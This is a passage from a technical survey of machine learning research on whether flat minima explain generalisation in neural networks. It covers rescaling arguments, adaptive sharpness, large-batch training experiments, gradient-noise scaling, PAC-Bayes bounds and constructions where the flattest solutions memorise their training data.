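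In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this fact to argue against flatness as an explanation of generalisation. The two-weight loss illustrates their argument if a is the weight into a ReLU, b is the weight out of it, and the input and target are both 1. Every positive pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs compute the same function. The Hessian at such a minimum has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries of 1, so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². λmax is therefore 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1.

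The sharper minimum is steep because b is so small. Raising b from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the output, while the same change at a = b = 1 raises the output by only 10%. The other common measures rise too:

| Measure | a = b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| λmax | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Average-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Keskar sharpness, ε = 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0073 |

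Dinh and colleagues proved that, in ReLU networks generally, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled into an equivalent one with λmax as large as you like. In a deep network, many eigenvalues can grow at once. Worst-case sharpness is also unreliable under rescaling, because one can shrink a layer until its norm is below ρ. A permitted perturbation can then set the whole layer to zero, which makes the network's output constant, so the worst-case loss is at least that of the best constant output.

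If flatness means the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss, every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is infinitely flat, because the valley along ab = 1 is infinitely long.

Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar flaw in Keskar sharpness when the search uses only a random subspace, but they found one for networks with weight normalisation, a technique that stores a group of weights as a length and a separate direction vector. Only the direction of that vector matters, so making it ten times longer leaves the network's outputs unchanged but divides the loss's curvature with respect to it by 100. A change of units also changes the curvature. If a weight w is written as 10u, the loss curves 100 times as much in u as in w.

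### What the argument proves

A minimum that is sharp by these measures need not generalise badly. The network with a = 10 and b = 0.1 computes the same function as its flatter counterpart, so it does exactly as well on new data. A high λmax alone therefore does not imply poor test accuracy.

Sharpness may still be useful for comparing the networks that training produces, because Dinh and colleagues constructed their sharp minima by rescaling, and training may seldom reach such minima. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, because the slopes (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a make a² and b² change at the same rate. Starting from a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, it ends near a = 1.04 and b = 0.96, where λmax is 2.01. To end at a = 10 and b = 0.1, it would have to start with a at about 10 or more. Real training has larger steps, noise and millions of weights, so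 experiments are needed to determine whether sharpness predicts test accuracy among the solutions training finds.

The rescaling objection also doesn't apply to λmax as a predictor of instability, because rescaling changes which learning rates are stable even though it doesn't change the network's outputs. The largest stable learning rate for plain gradient descent, 2/λmax, is 1 at a = b = 1 but only 0.02 at a = 10, b = 0.1.

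### Adaptive sharpness

In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) modified worst-case sharpness to account for rescaling by limiting the change to each weight in proportion to its size. *Adaptive sharpness* is the largest rise in loss over all weight changes d for which the vector of ratios dᵢ/|wᵢ| has length at most ρ. If rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, the changes allowed to it also become ten times larger, so the allowed changes still produce the same set of functions.

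In the two-weight example, a moves to a(1 + u) and b to b(1 + v), with u² + v² ≤ ρ². Since ab = 1 at a minimum, the new loss is

½[(1 + u)(1 + v) − 1]² ≈ ½(u + v)²

The approximate loss does not depend on a or b. It is largest at u = v = ρ/√2, where it equals ρ². A curvature of λ raises the loss by ½λρ² over a distance ρ, so the adaptive curvature is 2 at both minima.

The Hessian gives the same result if we multiply the entry in row i and column j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. At a = 10, b = 0.1, the diagonal entries 0.01 and 100 both become 1, and the other two stay at 1. The result is the Hessian at a = b = 1, whose top eigenvalue is 2.

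Kwon and colleagues also define a version in which all the weights of a convolutional filter share one scale, the length of the filter's weight vector. They do not scale the biases, which are constants added to a unit's input, because sharpness also depends on shifts in the biases that leave the network's output unchanged. They add a small constant to every scale for numerical stability, so the measure is not perfectly scale-free for weights close to zero.

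Keskar sharpness is only approximately a special case of adaptive sharpness, though Kwon and colleagues describe it as one because its box also grows with the weights. The box lets each weight move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1), and the extra 1 dominates when a weight is small. Keskar sharpness therefore still rises about ninefold in the table above, where λmax rises fiftyfold.

Adaptive sharpness is guaranteed to stay the same only when rescaling leaves the loss unchanged. Multiplying the output layer by ten multiplies the *logits*, the raw scores for each class, by ten. The network still picks the same class, but its probabilities become more extreme, which changes the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers, based on the probability of the correct class).

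Sharpness can fall simply because a network has become more confident. For a two-class classifier with one weight w and one example, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ), the probability of the right class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and the adaptive curvature is w²p(1 − p). This curvature is 0.17 at w = 5 and 0.0045 at w = 10, although both classifiers give the right answer. Cohen and colleagues explain the usual drop in λmax late in cross-entropy training in the same way.

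The remedy is *logit normalisation*, which divides the logits by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. Multiplying the output layer by ten then has no effect. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness with and without this step. They also checked that the main rescalings possible in residual networks leave adaptive sharpness unchanged, and that those in vision transformers leave it very nearly unchanged.

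### When weight size distorts the picture

Weight size can distort sharpness comparisons even when nobody deliberately rescales a network. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192, then plotted the loss along the straight line through the two solutions, as Keskar and colleagues had done. The small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one.

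They repeated the experiment with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update. The large-batch solution then looked considerably flatter than the small-batch one, although the small batch still gave better test accuracy. They saw the same reversal in ResNet-56, a deeper network, where the small batch's test error was 5.7 points lower without weight decay and 4.7 points lower with it.

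The reversal came from the size of the weights. Both runs trained for the same number of epochs, so the small-batch run made 64 times as many updates, and weight decay shrank its weights much more. Moving a fixed distance changes small weights by a larger proportion, which makes the minimum look sharp. The networks used batch normalisation, which brings each layer's outputs to a standard scale, so the size of the weights did not affect the predictions.

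Li and colleagues corrected for this with *filter normalisation*. They drew a random direction, rescaled its part for each filter to the length of that filter's weights, and plotted the loss along this direction. The large-batch minima now looked only slightly sharper than the small-batch ones, with and without weight decay, and had higher test error. Scaling each layer as a whole worked less well, and in one such plot the network with the worse test error had the flatter curve.

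These plots follow random directions, so the curvature they show is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This average reflects the trace more than λmax, so the plots can miss a few very steep directions.

### Other measures that withstand rescaling

*Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) proposes a measure that scales the rows and columns of each weight matrix to remove the effect of the known rescalings. According to Kwon and colleagues, this measure requires the gradient to be zero. The Fisher–Rao norm needs no Hessian. For each example, one multiplies every weight by the slope of the loss for that weight, adds up the products and squares the sum, then averages the squares over the examples. If a rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, its slope becomes ten times smaller, so their product stays the same.

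Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, use the weights of a single layer. If wₛ is row s of the layer's weight matrix and Hₛₜ contains the second derivatives for pairs of weights from rows s and t, relative flatness is

κ = Σ (wₛ · wₜ) × trace(Hₛₜ), summed over all pairs of rows s and t

A higher relative flatness (κ) means a sharper minimum, despite the name. For the output weight b in the two-weight example, κ is b² × a² = 1 at both minima. Rescaling whole layers, or single units elsewhere in the network, does not change κ, but rescaling the individual units that feed the chosen layer can, unless one first divides each unit's output by its standard deviation over the data.

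Petzka and colleagues compared several measures on 110 solutions of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, batch sizes, learning rates and starting weights. Relative flatness had the strongest correlation with the difference between training and test error. The Fisher–Rao norm had the weakest, even though rescaling does not change it and can change some of the other measures. Invariance to rescaling is therefore not enough to make a measure a good predictor.

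*Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2026) proposes measuring how uneven the eigenvalues of a layer's Hessian are instead of how large they are. Each eigenvalue is divided by the sum of them all, and Rényi sharpness is minus the Rényi entropy of the resulting shares, so it is lower when the shares are more even. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which leaves the shares unchanged. This holds for each layer's Hessian but not for the Hessian of the whole network. Because only the shares matter, a layer gets the same score whether its curvature is 100 in every direction or 0.01 in every direction.

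An approximation to an invariant measure may not itself be invariant. To save computation, some researchers replace the relative flatness of the last layer with an upper bound that contains the sum of that layer's squared weights. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that adding the same vector to every row of the layer changes all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. Exact relative flatness also stays the same, but the bound can grow without limit. With two classes and one feature, the rows 1 and −1 have squares that sum to 2. Adding 1 to both gives 2 and 0, whose squares sum to 4, so the bound doubles for the same classifier. Opazo fixes this by subtracting the average row before computing the bound, which gives the smallest value the bound can take under any such shift.

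## Experiments that retune training to close the large-batch gap

According to Shallue and colleagues, Keskar and colleagues kept the learning rate the same when they raised the batch size, so it may have been far too small for the large batch. The lower accuracy might therefore come from the training settings and have little to do with large batches themselves. Several groups have tested this by adjusting the settings for large batches, and they closed most of the gap, in many cases all of it.

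### Equal epochs or equal updates

After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, a run with a batch size of 256 has made about 19,500 updates, while a run with a batch size of 5,000 has made 1,000. The large-batch run would need about 1,950 epochs in total to make as many updates.

Comparing batch sizes at equal epochs therefore tends to favour small batches, which get more updates from the same examples, while comparing them at equal updates tends to favour large batches, which use more examples per update. In their main experiment, Keskar and colleagues fixed neither number and trained until the loss stopped improving. But further training can help even when progress seems to have stopped. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry kept training at a high learning rate after the error on held-out images had levelled off, and the final network was substantially more accurate.

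### Giving large batches as many updates

Hoffer and colleagues trained F1, C1 and C3 from the original comparison, plus three newer image classifiers. They used SGD with momentum, a small batch of 128 (256 for one network) and a large batch of 4,096. They then made three cumulative changes to the large-batch runs.

The first change was to multiply the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size, or about 5.7 for a 32-fold increase. The random part of an SGD update has a variance proportional to η²/B, so this rule keeps that variance constant.

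The next experiment changed batch normalisation, which standardises activations using the mean and variance of the batch. Each example's output therefore depends on the other examples in its batch, so changing the batch size also changes the training loss slightly. *Ghost batch normalisation* splits the large batch into groups of 128 and standardises each group separately.

Finally, they increased the number of epochs in proportion to the batch size, so that the large-batch runs made as many updates as the small-batch ones. The table gives the accuracy on held-out images.

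| Network | Dataset | Small batch | Large batch | + learning rate | + ghost normalisation | + equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.40% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44 | CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.10% | 88.60% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.50% | 63.20% |
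| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

The new learning rate and ghost normalisation need no extra epochs, and together they closed between 45% and 90% of the gap. With as many updates as the small batch, the large batch did better on five networks and came within 0.13 points on the sixth. This takes up to 32 times as much computation and saves no time, because the number of updates does not fall.

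Hoffer and colleagues attribute the result to how far the weights move during training. At every batch size, the distance from the starting weights grew with the logarithm of the number of updates. If distance is proportional to this logarithm, it is 43% greater after 19,500 updates than after 1,000. They argue that a network has to travel far to reach a wide minimum, but their explanation assumes that wide minima generalise better. They measured distance and accuracy but not the width of the minima, so their experiments do not test that assumption.

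### The linear scaling rule

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, closed the gap without extra epochs. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, for 90 epochs at every batch size. That is about 450,000 updates at a batch size of 256 and 14,000 at 8,192.

The *linear scaling rule* multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch size grows by a factor of k. With learning rate η, k small-batch updates move the weights by η times the sum of the k batch gradients. One update on the combined batch uses the average of those gradients, so it needs a learning rate of kη to make nearly the same move, provided the gradient hardly changes over the k small-batch updates.

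The rule breaks down at the start of training, when the gradient changes quickly. Goyal and colleagues therefore began at the small-batch learning rate of 0.1 and raised it a little at each update, reaching the full rate after five epochs. Gilmer and colleagues later linked the benefit of this kind of warmup to a fall in curvature. The table shows the top-1 error, the share of validation images for which the network's top-ranked class is wrong.

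| Batch size | Learning rate | Warmup | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | none | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | fixed at 0.1 for five epochs | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | gradual | 23.74% |
| 16,384 | 6.4 (linear rule) | gradual | 24.79% |

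With the linear rule and gradual warmup, a batch of 8,192 did as well as a batch of 256 to within random variation, and training took one hour on 256 processors instead of 29 hours on eight. Beyond 8,192 the error rose, and above 65,536 training diverged. Using a dataset five times larger barely changed the batch size at which accuracy began to fall.

In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, whenever a large batch gave a higher validation error, it also gave a higher training error. They concluded that large batches on ImageNet make the loss harder to minimise but do not make networks generalise worse. That conclusion does not carry over directly to the results of Keskar and colleagues, whose large-batch networks learned nearly all their training examples and still did worse on new ones.

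Hoffer and colleagues found that the linear rule worked less well than their own rule on CIFAR-10. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that AlexNet, an older image classifier, is hard to scale beyond a batch size of about 2,000 because training diverges at the higher learning rates. The linear rule works much better for networks with batch normalisation.

### The noise scale

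Both rules are meant to preserve the randomness of small-batch training, one for a fixed number of updates and the other for a fixed number of epochs. If each of T updates adds randomness with variance η²σ²/B, where σ² is the variance between examples, the total variance is Tη²σ²/B. With the number of updates fixed, this total stays constant if η grows in proportion to √B. With the number of epochs fixed, T shrinks in proportion to 1/B, so η has to grow in proportion to B.

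*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) models SGD as a continuous downhill drift with random noise. An update with learning rate η counts as η/N units of time, where N is the number of training examples. Each update adds variance η²σ²/B, where B is the batch size and σ² is the variance of the gradient across individual examples. One unit of time contains N/η updates, so it adds variance ηNσ²/B. The *noise scale* is the part of this that the training settings control, about ηN/B. Its exact value is η(N/B − 1), which is zero when the batch is the whole training set.

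With 50,000 examples and a learning rate of η = 0.1, the noise scale is 19.4 at a batch size of 256 and 0.9 at 5,000. Restoring it to 19.4 at the larger batch size would take a learning rate of about 2. Momentum m multiplies the noise scale by 1/(1 − m), so the usual m = 0.9 makes it ten times larger.

If gradient noise affects generalisation, there should be a best noise scale, and the best batch size should grow in proportion to the learning rate and the training set size. Smith and Le tested this with a small network on MNIST. At a fixed learning rate, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. This best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over a hundredfold range, and to the training set size above about 20,000 examples. Penalising large weights also made the gap between batches of 30 and 1,000 much smaller, although the penalty does not change the gradient noise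 formula.

They believe that noise drives the weights towards broad minima. Their network experiments measured accuracy, but Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) also measured curvature in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*. For a fixed dataset, the noise scale depends only on η/B, so they trained a four-layer network on small pictures of clothing using many combinations of learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. They kept only networks with about 100% training accuracy. Higher η/B went with lower λmax and higher validation accuracy. Runs with the same η/B had similar accuracy even when their batch sizes differed.

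They also varied the noise during training by moving either the learning rate or the batch size up and down by a factor of five. The two methods had nearly the same effect on CIFAR-10. Varying the learning rate gave a λmax of 11.0 and a test accuracy of 90.23%, and varying the batch size gave 9.0 and 90.24%. Keeping both constant gave 19.5 and 88.17%.

Jastrzębski and colleagues treat the loss near a zero-loss minimum as a quadratic bowl and assume that the gradient noise has the same covariance as the Hessian. They derive that the average loss under this noise is η/(4B) times the trace of the Hessian, which measures sharpness. For an average loss of 0.01 at a learning rate η of 0.1, the trace is 20 at a batch size of 50 and 2,000 at 5,000. Numerical results in Luo and Wang's *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (2020) suggest that this relationship may not hold outside the special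 case that Jastrzębski and colleagues considered.

Scaling the learning rate with the batch size also fails when both are too large, and it fails at lower values on a smaller training set. Even where it works, these experiments change sharpness and accuracy together, so noise could affect accuracy without acting through sharpness.

### Tuning every batch size separately

Shallue and colleagues retuned the settings at every batch size, so that the breakdown of a scaling rule would not be mistaken for a failure of large batches. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of network, dataset and optimiser. For each batch size they usually ran 100 trials with different learning rates, momentum values and, where used, learning-rate schedules. They then counted the updates the fastest trial needed to reach a target error on held-out data.

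On every workload, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates needed to reach the target. The benefit then shrank, and eventually larger batches saved no updates. The halving stopped at a batch size of 16 on some workloads and 8,192 on others. A larger batch never needed more updates. The best learning rate did not consistently follow either the linear or the square-root rule, and it sometimes fell as the batch grew.

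The optimiser also made a difference. Earlier researchers, using plain SGD, had found that the accuracy of ResNet-8, a small image classifier, fell at batch sizes above 16 when they fixed the number of epochs. With Nesterov momentum, Shallue and colleagues could raise the batch size to 256 before needing extra epochs.

*Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue et al., 2019) found no evidence that larger batches necessarily harm performance on new data. When simple networks were trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST until further training barely helped, the differences between batch sizes were tiny and could have been due to chance.

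However, their ResNet-50 could not reach 25% error on ImageNet at batch sizes above 16,384 until they added *label smoothing*, which trains the network to give slightly less than 100% probability to the correct class. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to a percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones. Large batches therefore needed extra regularisation (a technique that discourages overfitting) that small batches did not.

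### A gap that survives tuning

*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that tuning the learning rate is sometimes not enough to close the large-batch gap. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at every batch size, with ghost batch normalisation over 64 images, and searched for the learning rate with the best test accuracy. The *effective learning rate* in the table is η/(1 − m), where m is the momentum coefficient.

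| Batch size | Test accuracy | Final training loss | Best effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5% | 0.232 | 4 |
| 2,048 | 94.9% | 0.058 | 8 |
| 8,192 | 94.6% | 0.017 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 92.5% | 0.019 | 32 |
| 32,768 | 89.9% | 0.039 | 32 |

Training loss was lower at a batch size of 32,768 than at 2,048, but test accuracy was 5 points lower. Neither too few updates nor a failure to minimise the loss can explain the lower accuracy.

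Smith and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of noise. Keeping η/B constant requires a higher learning rate as the batch grows, but plain gradient descent becomes unstable when η exceeds 2/λmax. Above a certain batch size, the curvature therefore prevents large-batch training from having as much noise as small-batch training. This explanation fits the two largest batches, where η/B was a half and a quarter of its value at 2,048. It fits the batch of 8,192 less well, because η/B was an eighth of its value at 2,048 but accuracy was only 0.3 points lower.

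They note that their conclusions apply only to the networks and learning-rate schedule they used. They also kept the weight penalty fixed, so the experiment does not rule out closing the gap with stronger regularisation.

### Full-batch training with explicit regularisation

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 training images for every update. They still applied random flips and crops to the images, but there was no noise from sampling batches.

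| Training method | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times as many epochs, slower warmup | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty computed on groups of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

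Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold, 0.25 here, which limits how far one update can move the weights. Geiping and colleagues also added directly to the loss a small multiple of the average squared size of the batch gradients, a penalty that SGD approximately minimises anyway.

Suppose the training set consists of two groups of images, and the slope of the loss for some weight is 3 on one group and −3 on the other. The slopes average to zero, so ordinary full-batch descent leaves the weight unchanged. But the penalty is on the average squared slope, which is 9, so it pushes the weight towards a value where both groups have small slopes. The groups stay fixed throughout training, so the penalty adds no randomness.

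The full-batch run matched SGD with 39 times fewer updates, although it processed ten times as many images. Adding the same penalty to small-batch SGD raised its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which fits the idea that SGD already has this bias. The method also worked on several other networks. To remove the randomness from flips and crops, Geiping and colleagues generated a fixed set of ten altered copies of every image before training. Full-batch training on this set reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD. Good accuracy on this dataset therefore does not require sampling noise or a large number of updates.

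They also plotted the loss along random directions around the trained weights. Ordinary full-batch training gave a noticeably sharper solution than SGD, while full-batch training with clipping and the penalty gave one about as flat as SGD's. This agrees with the sharpness explanation, but clipping and the penalty may improve accuracy in other ways. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation, which targets sharpness directly, brought no significant gain in their full-batch runs.

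### Results from 2025 and 2026

Large-batch gaps still appear in recent experiments. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports 2.25 points lower test accuracy at a batch size of 2,048 than at 32, with 100% training accuracy at both. The researchers increased the learning rate 64-fold, in proportion to the batch size. Shallue and colleagues found that such scaling rules do not hold indefinitely, so separate tuning at each batch size might have narrowed the gap.

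*Tula* (2026), a study of distributed training, found that ResNet-50's accuracy fell steadily as the batch size grew to 4,096. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 82% at a batch size of 128 to 37% at 2,048. A drop that large probably means that training itself went badly, especially since AlexNet had already proved hard to train with large batches in 2017.

Large batches may also be harder to tune. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) varied each setting of the Adam optimiser around its best value and found that small batches were much less sensitive than large ones to errors in every setting. It proposes that this is because large batches need large steps, which depend on the shape of the loss further from the current weights. An equally careful search can therefore leave a large batch further from its best result. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance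 Principle* (2025), language-model runs that began with a batch of 512 before moving to 8,192 responded to their settings much as small-batch runs do.

Some experiments still confound batch size with the number of updates. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) notes that earlier work found that Adam's advantage over SGD on language models almost vanished at small batch sizes. That work fixed the number of training examples, so its small-batch runs also made more updates.

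### What retuning leaves of the sharpness explanation

Retuning experiments weaken the premise of Keskar and colleagues' inference, because they show that the effect of a large batch on accuracy depends on other training choices. At a batch size of 8,192, Goyal and colleagues obtained errors from 23.74% to 41.67% by changing only the learning rate and the warmup. Keskar and colleagues' comparison therefore describes large batches under one set of training choices.

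None of these experiments tests whether sharpness affects accuracy. Hoffer, Goyal, Shallue and their colleagues compared errors and losses, so their retuning results don't show whether the improved large-batch networks were flat. If they were, the sharpness explanation could still be right, because the better settings could have worked by leading to flatter minima. If the networks were as sharp as before, the explanation would be much less plausible. Jastrzębski and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues did examine the landscape and found that flatter solutions had higher accuracy, but their training changes could have caused both the flatness and the accuracy. To test whether sharpness itself matters, researchers need to change it while keeping the batch size, learning rate and number of updates the same.

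## Theorems on flatness and generalisation

In a proof, one can fix the model and the data and compare every solution that fits them, whereas in an experiment it is hard to change sharpness without changing something else. Researchers have proved that flatness helps generalisation in a few simple models, and have built others in which the flattest solutions fail on new data.

### A bound for a randomly perturbed network

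The best-known general argument uses a *PAC-Bayes bound* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, give a simple version. Take the trained weights w and add random noise u, drawing each entry independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

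average of L_test(w + u) ≤ average of L(w + u) + 4√[(‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2n/δ)) / n]

L is the training loss, L_test is the expected loss on new examples, n is the number of training examples, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Both averages are over the noise. The small probability δ, such as 0.05, allows for the chance that the training examples are unrepresentative.

Flatness affects the bound through the average of L(w + u), which equals the training loss at w plus the average-case sharpness. Near a minimum, this sharpness is about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. Raising σ therefore increases the average training loss but shrinks the weight-norm term. In a flat network, the average loss rises only a little when σ is large, so the bound can be lower.

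Suppose two networks each have zero training loss, ‖w‖² = 2,500 and 50,000 training examples, and take δ = 0.05. If the flat network's Hessian trace is 0.2, noise with σ = 1 raises its training loss by 0.1. The norm term is 0.64, so the bound is 0.74. If the sharp network's trace is 20, σ must be 0.1 to keep the rise at 0.1, and the norm term is then 6.3. No other σ brings the sharp network's bound below 1, so the bound is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

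The norm term measures how far training has moved the weights from a *prior*, a distribution over networks that one chooses before seeing the data. Here the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ. A weight of 1 contributes 50 to ‖w‖²/(2σ²) when σ = 0.1 and only 0.5 when σ = 1. As in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument, a weight that can be specified less precisely takes less information to describe.

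Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proved a worst-case bound to motivate SAM. Under some technical conditions, the test loss at weights w is at most the highest training loss within a distance ρ of w, plus an increasing function of ‖w‖²/ρ². The exact function depends heavily on details of the proof, so they replaced it with a standard L2 penalty. The bound therefore does not guarantee that SAM improves test accuracy.

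### Why a valid bound can rank networks wrongly

An upper bound limits how high the test loss can be but does not determine its value. Two networks with bounds of 0.7 and 0.9 could have test losses of 0.12 and 0.08, respectively. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Bounds based on the VC dimension get worse as it grows, but in practice it is typically higher for models that generalise better.

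Rescaling the weights can make the bound much worse without changing the function the network computes, and so without changing how well it generalises. In the two-weight example, going from a = b = 1 to a = 10, b = 0.1 raises both the trace and ‖w‖² from 2 to about 100.

The bound also applies to the average perturbed network instead of the trained one. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) mentions a later development, deterministic PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to the trained network itself.

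Researchers who use sharpness as a predictor often drop the norm term. Jiang and colleagues derive some measures that keep it and others that use only 1/σ², where σ is the amount of noise the network tolerates. The theorem does not support using 1/σ² alone, because a network can tolerate a lot of noise just because its weights are large.

Neyshabur and colleagues found that the norm matters in practice too. They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images plus varying numbers of images with random labels. Every network classified the 10,000 images correctly, but test error rose with the number of random labels. Keskar sharpness did not track this rise well. Combining average-case sharpness with the norm worked better, because networks with higher test error had larger norms at the same sharpness. The combination still did not explain why MNIST networks kept improving as they grew beyond 128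 hidden units.

### A flattest network that memorises its examples

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved that a network can fit its training data with the lowest possible sharpness and still fail on every new example. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs with biases, and the loss is squared error. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and compare only networks that fit all n training examples exactly.

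At zero training loss, the trace is twice the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, averaged over the training examples. Suppose only one hidden unit is active for an example, with activation α. Its output weight must be 1/α or −1/α to give the right label. The squared slope of the output with respect to this weight is α², and the squared slopes for the unit's d input weights and its bias add up to (d + 1)/α². The total is smallest when α² = √(d + 1), where it equals 2√(d + 1). Wen and colleagues proved that having several active units cannot give a lower value. The trace of a network that fits the data is therefore at least 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30.

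For these inputs, one can build a memorising network of this kind by giving each training example its own hidden unit:

1. For the example xᵢ, set the unit's input weights to αxᵢ and its bias to −α(d − 1).
2. The dot product of xᵢ with itself is d, and with any other possible input it is at most d − 2. The unit's activation is therefore α for xᵢ and zero for every other input.
3. Set the unit's output weight to yᵢ/α, where yᵢ is the label of xᵢ.

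This network fits every training example with exactly one active unit, so its trace is the lowest possible. But it outputs 0 for every input outside the training set. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it fails on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

A network that uses only four units is just as flat and is correct on every input. Each unit responds to one combination of signs, s₁ and s₂, in the first two input coordinates. Its input weights are αs₁ and αs₂ for those two coordinates and zero for the rest, its bias is −α, and its output weight is s₁s₂/α. For any input, only the matching unit is active, and its activation is α, so the trace is again 4√(d + 1), the same as for the network that memorises.

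Removing the biases reverses the result. A unit without a bias cannot be inactive for both x and −x unless its weighted input is exactly zero, so it cannot be active for only one example. Wen and colleagues proved that when the number of training examples n is somewhat larger than d, all the flattest networks without biases have a low test loss, of order d/n up to logarithmic factors.

They also trained such networks with SAM, one example at a time, with d = 30 and 100 training examples. Without biases, the network reached perfect test accuracy. With biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but one with much worse test accuracy. They then added a simplified form of layer normalisation, which scales the vector of hidden activations to length 1. Memorising networks were again among the flattest, but this time SAM reached almost perfect test accuracy.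 So something other than flatness must influence which of the equally flat networks SAM finds.

### Flat and sharp minimisers of a convex loss

Flat solutions can generalise poorly even in problems without a neural network. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, studied stochastic convex optimisation, which minimises an average of bowl-shaped losses using a random sample of them. They call a minimum flat only if the loss is zero everywhere within distance ρ of it.

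Their construction has 2ⁿ + 1 weights for n training examples. For each training example, each of the first 2ⁿ weights is on or off with equal probability, and the last weight is always on. The loss on a training example is zero if the vector of weights that are on has length at most ρ, and ½(length − ρ)² otherwise.

With ten training examples, there are 1,024 weights, and each example switches each weight on or off. Each weight has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being off in all ten examples, so the chance that at least one weight is off every time is about 63%. Setting that weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives zero training loss, and moving the weights any distance up to ρ keeps the training loss at zero. A new example switches this weight on half the time. If ρ = 0.2, the loss on such an example is 0.32, so the test loss is 0.16.

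Setting the last weight to ρ and the others to 0 gives a sharp minimum, because raising the last weight by a small amount δ increases the loss by ½δ². But the loss there is zero on every possible example, so this minimum generalises perfectly.

Setting every weight to 0 also gives a flat minimum with zero test loss, so Schliserman and colleagues asked whether an algorithm that looks for flat minima would find a good one. They analysed sharpness-aware gradient descent, which updates the weights using the gradient at the point of highest loss within a distance r. By combining many copies of a similar construction, they made the algorithm move slightly towards a bad solution at each step. For some settings, it reaches a flat minimum whose test loss stays above a fixed constant however many examples it trains on. Ordinary gradient descent generalises optimally in the same setting. They also proved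 that SAM, which approximates the search for the highest loss, can end at a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists.

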